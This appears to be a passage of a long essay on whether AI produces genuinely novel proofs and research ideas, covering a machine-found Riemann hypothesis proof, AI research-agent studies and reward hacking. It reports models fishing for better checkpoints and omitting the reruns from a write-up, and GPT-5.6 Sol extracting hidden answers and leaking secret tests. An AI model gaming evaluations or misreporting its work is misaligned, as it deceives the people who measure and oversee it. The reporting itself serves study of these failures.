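In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. If a perfect solution exists, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable determines the value of every variable connected to it, and there are only k choices. But if the best solution satisfies only 99% of the constraints, the conjecture implies that, for large enough k, finding a solution that satisfies even 1% is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

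Proofs in this area depend on codes that store a value with a lot of redundancy, so a test can detect errors after reading only a few symbols. The standard choice, the long code, stores a value by listing the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about it. If there are ten possible values, that takes 2^10 = 1,024 answers.

The model's proof uses neither the long code nor a known compressed version called the short code. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, called the proof's recursive construction "some alien craziness" in text messages that Aaronson published. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked Astra, OpenAI's model, how reliably the proof's central test accepts correct codewords and how reliably it rejects bad ones. Astra put together the answers to these two basic questions from claims scattered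 throughout the paper.

Moshkovitz sent these messages on the evening of the release, and many of her complaints were about the writing. For example, the paper cited earlier work without discussing why the model could use it despite known impossibility results. A reader who has to search for a proof's basic claims can't yet tell how difficult its ideas are.

Moshkovitz also thought there "maybe" is a proof based on the half-space code, which she considers natural. If someone finds one, the strange code will be only one of several ways to prove the theorem. If nobody does, people may still learn to use the strange code, and she wrote that there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

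### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x times a logarithm, which is the best possible bound.

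On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found by working with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments.

Checks settled the proof's correctness within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the result, but leaves the new ideas for mathematicians to explain.

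Alpöge says little about those ideas in his note, and writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it. At one page an hour, reading it would take about 125 working years. The number theorist Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim did.

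Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. He believes mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty shows "our setup is just dumb at the moment". This is plausible because good definitions can greatly shorten a proof. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing a framework in which it was easy to state.

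The simplification had already begun by the end of November:

| Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code, 20 November | 17 million lines | Any explanation |
| Michael Rubinstein's guide, second draft, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Lean code by Luke Sernau and colleagues, 25 November | 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition | No step of the proof |
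| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Some steps, taken on trust |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shorter proof | 45 pages | Most of the detail |

At one line per second, the original code would take about 590 eight-hour days to read, and the readable edition of the shorter version would take about ten. Most of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof. Anthropic's second attempt at a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also shorter, at a seventh of the length of the first.

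The prose accounts are still far from complete. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the guide a working draft. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader can see how the main parts fit together, but not why each is true.

The central idea came from Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found a way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. This analogue concerns how many points lie on a curve. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, where a zero of multiplicity m counts m times. If you can build a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then m × N is at most D, so N is at most D/m. With a degree of 1,000 and zeros of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100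 points.

Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. By Maier's account, the decisive step was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude. The idea extends a human method with a human tool, so it is hardly alien, but no one could use it from a summary like this one. It is also unclear how many people could follow the full argument. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

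Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to a more general hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the result still depends on three published theorems. The extension shows that the proof contains a reusable idea, but it is weaker evidence that people understand the idea, because AI does much of the work in such projects. If mathematicians still can't make such extensions themselves after several years of study, that would be the best evidence so far of a proof beyond human understanding.

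### Readable proofs can mislead

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another expert, had already spent months on the draft. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the post, readers had used AI models to find problems in it. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the proof into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Nobody had read the machine proof, but it was right, unlike Masullo's readable one.

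A readable account can also describe a different proof from the one the computer checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The accounts by Rubinstein and Adriazola carry the same risk, because AI models wrote much of the text. An interactive guide by Bartosz Naskręcki guards against this by linking its explanation of the Riemann proof to individual lines of the Lean code.

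### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, mathematicians first faced a famous proof that nobody could check by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their idea was simple. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. For each arrangement on the list, the proof shows that an even smaller map would also need five colours, which is a contradiction. But the list had nearly 2,000 entries, and the calculations took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

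Many mathematicians were uneasy about this proof. *Even more on AI and math* explains their unease by distinguishing between a proof's role in making sure that a statement is correct and its role in giving insight into why. Before computers, the best way to be sure of a result was usually to understand it, so a proof rarely did one without the other.

Doubts about correctness faded slowly. In 1997 four other mathematicians published a version with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof that a computer could check from start to finish, 29 years after the original. The same kind of check took a day for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the tools already existed and he had written the proof for them.

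People knew the strategy for proving the four-colour theorem from the start and left only the individual cases to a machine, whereas Claude supplied a central idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that experts are still trying to learn. Simplifying the proofs may not help people understand both equally well. A long list of cases might never yield a deeper reason, however well people understand the strategy, but Alpöge's proof has connections to well-developed theories that mathematicians can study.

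### Digesting a proof after someone finds it

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, calls the work that follows a discovery "proof digestion". In his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he said it includes exposition, refereeing, publication and what he calls canonicalization. A result reaches that last stage when mathematicians have found "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process, and wants mathematicians to give more credit for it and less for being first.

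Tao applied the idea on 20 November by ranking three new AI-assisted results from most to least digested: a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids, a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Alpöge's Lean code.

How hard a result is to understand depends partly on how much work people have done on it. Fan Hui saw the purpose of move 37 within seconds, though nobody has fully explained its strength. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had simpler proofs after two days and an elementary one after a month. The Riemann proof was only partly explained after ten days. These times depend on how many experts tried and what help they had, so they don't measure the difficulty of the ideas alone.

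The evidence so far favours "not yet understood". The two proofs that attracted the most follow-up work both became much simpler within weeks, and the PCP theorem shows that it is not unusual for a proof to be hard to understand at first. However, famous results attract far more readers than ordinary ones, so these two proofs may not be typical. AI systems also helped with most of the simplification, and Tao calls their record as explainers "decidedly mixed", because they dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones.

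For most machine proofs, the obstacle to understanding may be a shortage of readers. If each of the roughly 700 papers in the October release needed three specialists for two months, reading them all would take about 350 person-years, or a little over 4% of the annual working time of the roughly 8,000 research mathematicians at American universities. They could manage one such release a year, but a weekly release would require more than twice as many mathematicians. Many proofs might then remain unread even if people could understand every one of them.

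### Who decides which proofs matter

If mathematicians can't digest everything, they have to choose what to take in. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people should make this choice. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because that puts mathematicians in the role of spectators. He wants them to ask what they want to happen.

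Braverman writes that mathematicians could once judge a result largely by whether it solved a famous problem or helped to solve one, but that this no longer works when machines can produce hard proofs easily. Critics may accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts if they now reward something else, but Braverman considers this part of the job, much as appraisers would be expected to lower the price of gold if someone learned to make it.

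He accepts that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but insists that a machine can't decide what matters to us. This holds even if AI systems become better than people at proposing good questions, because people would still choose their own aims. He also thinks society needs many mathematically trained people to keep control of machines that do most of the thinking.

Braverman's argument doesn't require people to understand every proof, since a community can value a theorem it can't yet explain. But the community's choices would be poorly informed if it understood very little. Someone who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true can't tell whether the chain of theta lifts is an important new tool or a detour that a better proof will avoid. Braverman partly recognises this when he writes that a community is a credible judge only if many of its members actively do mathematics.

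## Does the novelty carry over where success cannot be checked exactly?

Most work has no equivalent of Go's final score or a proof checker. A medical hypothesis, a business strategy or a research plan may take months to try out, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. For a long time, nobody can tell whether a strange proposal is brilliant or wrong. This also makes it harder to train a system to produce good new ideas, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that somebody detects.

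Research on AI lies somewhere in between. Researchers can measure how well a model does on a test, but the result varies by chance from one training run to the next. Suppose a new training method raises a model's average score by 2 points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If researchers run the old and new methods once each, the new one will look worse 32% of the time. With 20 runs of each, that falls to under 2%, but the test takes 20 times as much computation. A game program can average out such noise over millions of games, but a research team usually can't do enough runs, so it will sometimes abandon good ideas.

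### Rediscovering a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. The models had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

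On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Epoch compared the two after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). With the noise in the example above, the best of ten runs of a useless method would score 4.6 points above its true level on average, more than twice the real improvement of the good method. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

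The test measures whether a model can find a new idea and carry it out, and the models had trouble with both. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 started to build it and stopped after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

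It is also unclear how often people would succeed. Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, and many human projects of the same size produce nothing comparable. If only one human team in 50 would find such a method with 3,000 GPU-hours, a few failures by models would be weak evidence of how they compare with people.

An exact score does not guarantee new ideas either. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to improve a fixed score without internet access, and found that none produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones. A contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible provides some evidence to the contrary. According to the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable introduced new ideas, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly made small adjustments such as shortening the training schedule.

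### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. They gave the main question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

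They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The paper on personas got 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either paper received in any category. Both authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help apart from a fix to the software they ran on.

The agents failed mainly because they abandoned promising ideas too soon. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. After several rounds, they had only their weakest ideas left. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

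A researcher with good judgement sometimes persists with an idea after a bad first result, because the experiment was too small to settle the matter. A game program needs this judgement less, because it can keep losing games while it learns. The study team disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early conclusions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan disclose that they were already known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. But a second test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures.

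Stronger models have come out since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at the tasks its researchers give agents every day. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

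This range doesn't match how easily people can check the work. Agents did worst on code, even though engineers can test whether it runs and how fast it is. Some tasks are hard even when their results can be checked. The overall rise is also hard to interpret because, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

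Finishing a task that someone else defined is mostly a quantitative contribution. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But the interviews in its November report suggest this is beginning to change. The Rundown AI says staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Outsiders don't know what Codex's insights were, so they can't tell whether people would have missed them.

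### Ideas judged on paper and after a trial

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared research ideas from people with ideas from a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* More than 100 researchers in natural language processing took part, some writing ideas and others reviewing them without knowing which came from the model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8) but slightly less feasible.

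The model could produce far more ideas than the people, but it soon began mostly repeating itself. Of the 4,000 short ideas it wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. The formula for repeated sampling assumes independent attempts, and these were far from independent. The people may not have offered their best work, since most thought up an idea just for the study.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other researchers reviewed the papers blind. After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

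So reviewers who saw only a description could recognise that an idea was unusual, but they overestimated how good it was. The equivalent in Go would be judging move 37 by how much it surprised the commentators. The studies used a model from 2024, and today's models may produce better ideas, but the problem with judging ideas from descriptions doesn't depend on the model.

If a language model could judge novelty reliably, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested this with 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Models read the earlier work that had inspired each paper and proposed five questions. Other models rated these as highly novel and often preferred them to the question the paper had pursued. Human experts much more often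 preferred the paper's question, and found many of the models' questions too narrow.

The scoring favoured the models, since it compared the best of five model questions with a single human one. If a judge ranked all six at random, one of the model's five would come first 83% of the time. But the human questions also had an advantage, because they came from highly cited papers. The disagreement between human and machine judges is more informative than either group's preference. A model trained to score well with the machine judges would learn to write questions that sound new.

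Kirgis and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their agents' own reviews. In about fifteen rounds, the reviews never recommended accepting a draft, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. This may mean models can already judge research better than they can do it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

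### The co-scientist's hypothesis

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses and criticise each other's proposals. Hassabis writes that, in a test with Imperial College London, the system independently proposed an explanation of antimicrobial resistance that a team there had taken years to work out and confirm in the laboratory.

The Imperial team, led by José Penadés, studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for resistance. These pieces build their own protein shell but need a tail, which they take from viruses that infect bacteria. The team wanted to know how the same pieces reach many species. It had concluded, but had not yet published, that the pieces can use tails from many viruses, each suited to different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after about two days.

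The system couldn't have copied the answer from a published paper, but it had most of the parts. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system's input included a 2023 paper by the same team about how these pieces take tails. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already published, "but in different bits". In 2023, the researchers assumed the pieces could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. The co-scientist may have succeeded because it wasn't limited by this assumption, much as Krenn's program succeeded with the photon experiment.

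Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the researchers' several years is also unfair, because the researchers spent much of that time on laboratory work to show that the hypothesis was true. They also had to discover that the question was worth asking, whereas they gave the co-scientist a question they knew had an answer.

Matching a human finding can show only that a system is fast or doesn't depend on copying, not that it goes beyond people, because at least one group of people had already found the same thing. One of the co-scientist's other hypotheses is a better candidate. Penadés told the BBC that his team had never thought of it and had begun to investigate. If it proves correct, it will be evidence that a group of specialists missed something, though one success among several guesses could be luck.

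Biologists have since confirmed a prediction that nobody had published. In October 2025 Google and Yale University described C2S-Scale, a language model trained on measurements of individual cells. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one, silmitasertib, would make certain cells more visible to the immune system, but only alongside a low dose of interferon, a protein that cells use as an alarm signal. In laboratory tests on human cells, the combination increased a measure of this visibility by about 50%. A large enough laboratory could have tested all the drugs, so the model's advantage looks quantitative.

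Researchers could compare a system's scientific judgement with that of leading specialists by collecting hypotheses from both, hiding who proposed each one, and testing them all. To show better judgement, the system would have to be right more often on hypotheses the specialists considered unlikely. Each test might take months, so a hypothesis in biology gives a much weaker training signal than a game of Go.

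### The same search aimed at a faulty score

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* argues that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and reward hacking. A program that makes enough attempts will find a rare flaw in the scoring just as it would find an equally unlikely good move, and reinforcement learning then makes it repeat whatever scored well more often.

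The score alone does not show which kind of discovery the program has made. The difference rarely matters in Go, because players want to win and the score records who won, but in most other work the score is only a proxy for what people want.

*AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that sought out hallucinations in a video game to fake success. Martin Klissarov and colleagues had described such an agent in 2023. Its task in the dungeon game NetHack was to find the Oracle, a character who is hard to reach. It learned to eat something hallucinogenic, which makes the game display monsters as random other characters. Once a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the automatic test counted the task as complete. The solution is rare and takes several steps, and a player who thought of it would seem clever, so it is worthless only because the designers wanted the agent to find the real Oracle.

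A system can also learn to mislead human judges. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the opinions of people who watched short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. An agent trained on experts' opinions of its research could similarly learn to write papers that look convincing even if they are wrong.

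Current models still find such shortcuts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions with hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

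This made it nearly impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. R&D World reports three results for Sol:

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

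METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If even software tests leave this much doubt, a high score on a task that is harder to check is poor evidence of superhuman ability until someone has examined how the system got that score.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by their agents, which dropped attractive claims that the data didn't support. But the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats until their papers had little substance. Such caution is more honest than faking success, but it doesn't lead to new discoveries either.

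### Inventing a game as good as Go

Hassabis's standard for true invention is a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. Programs can already invent games. In 2007 Ludi, a program by the game researcher Cameron Browne, produced Yavalath, in which a player wins by getting four stones in a row but loses by getting three first. A publisher later sold the game. Ludi tested each candidate game by playing both sides and measuring features such as how often matches ended in a draw. Yavalath shows that an automatic search can find a good small game, but nobody has studied it as people have studied Go.

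Depth is the easiest part of the standard to measure. One method is to count a game's levels of skill, where players at each level beat those one level below in three games out of four. Each level corresponds to about 191 Elo points. Go has about 17 such levels between Crazy Stone, at about 1,900, and AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, and many more below Crazy Stone.

A program could easily hack this measure. For example, it could take an existing game and define one round of a new game as 101 rounds of the old one. A player who used to win 60% of the time would now win 98% of the time. The rating gap between the same two players would grow from about 70 points to about 680, so the new game would seem to have almost ten times as many levels, even though nobody has to learn anything new to play it.

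Elegance is harder to score. Short rules are one sign of it, but many games with short rules are dull. Whether a game is worthy of study depends on what people find in it over many years, and its popularity also depends on marketing and on who else plays. Go earned its reputation over thousands of years, and a training process that had to wait even ten years for each reward would learn almost nothing.

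The standard is also far above ordinary human ability. Very few people, if any, have designed a game that others study as deeply as Go, so an AI that fails to do so may still be as inventive as the best living designers. In a more practical test, players would receive a mixture of new games by AI systems and by leading designers, without being told which are which, and researchers would record which games they still choose to play a year later. This could show whether AI systems design better games than people do now, but not whether any of the games will last like Go.
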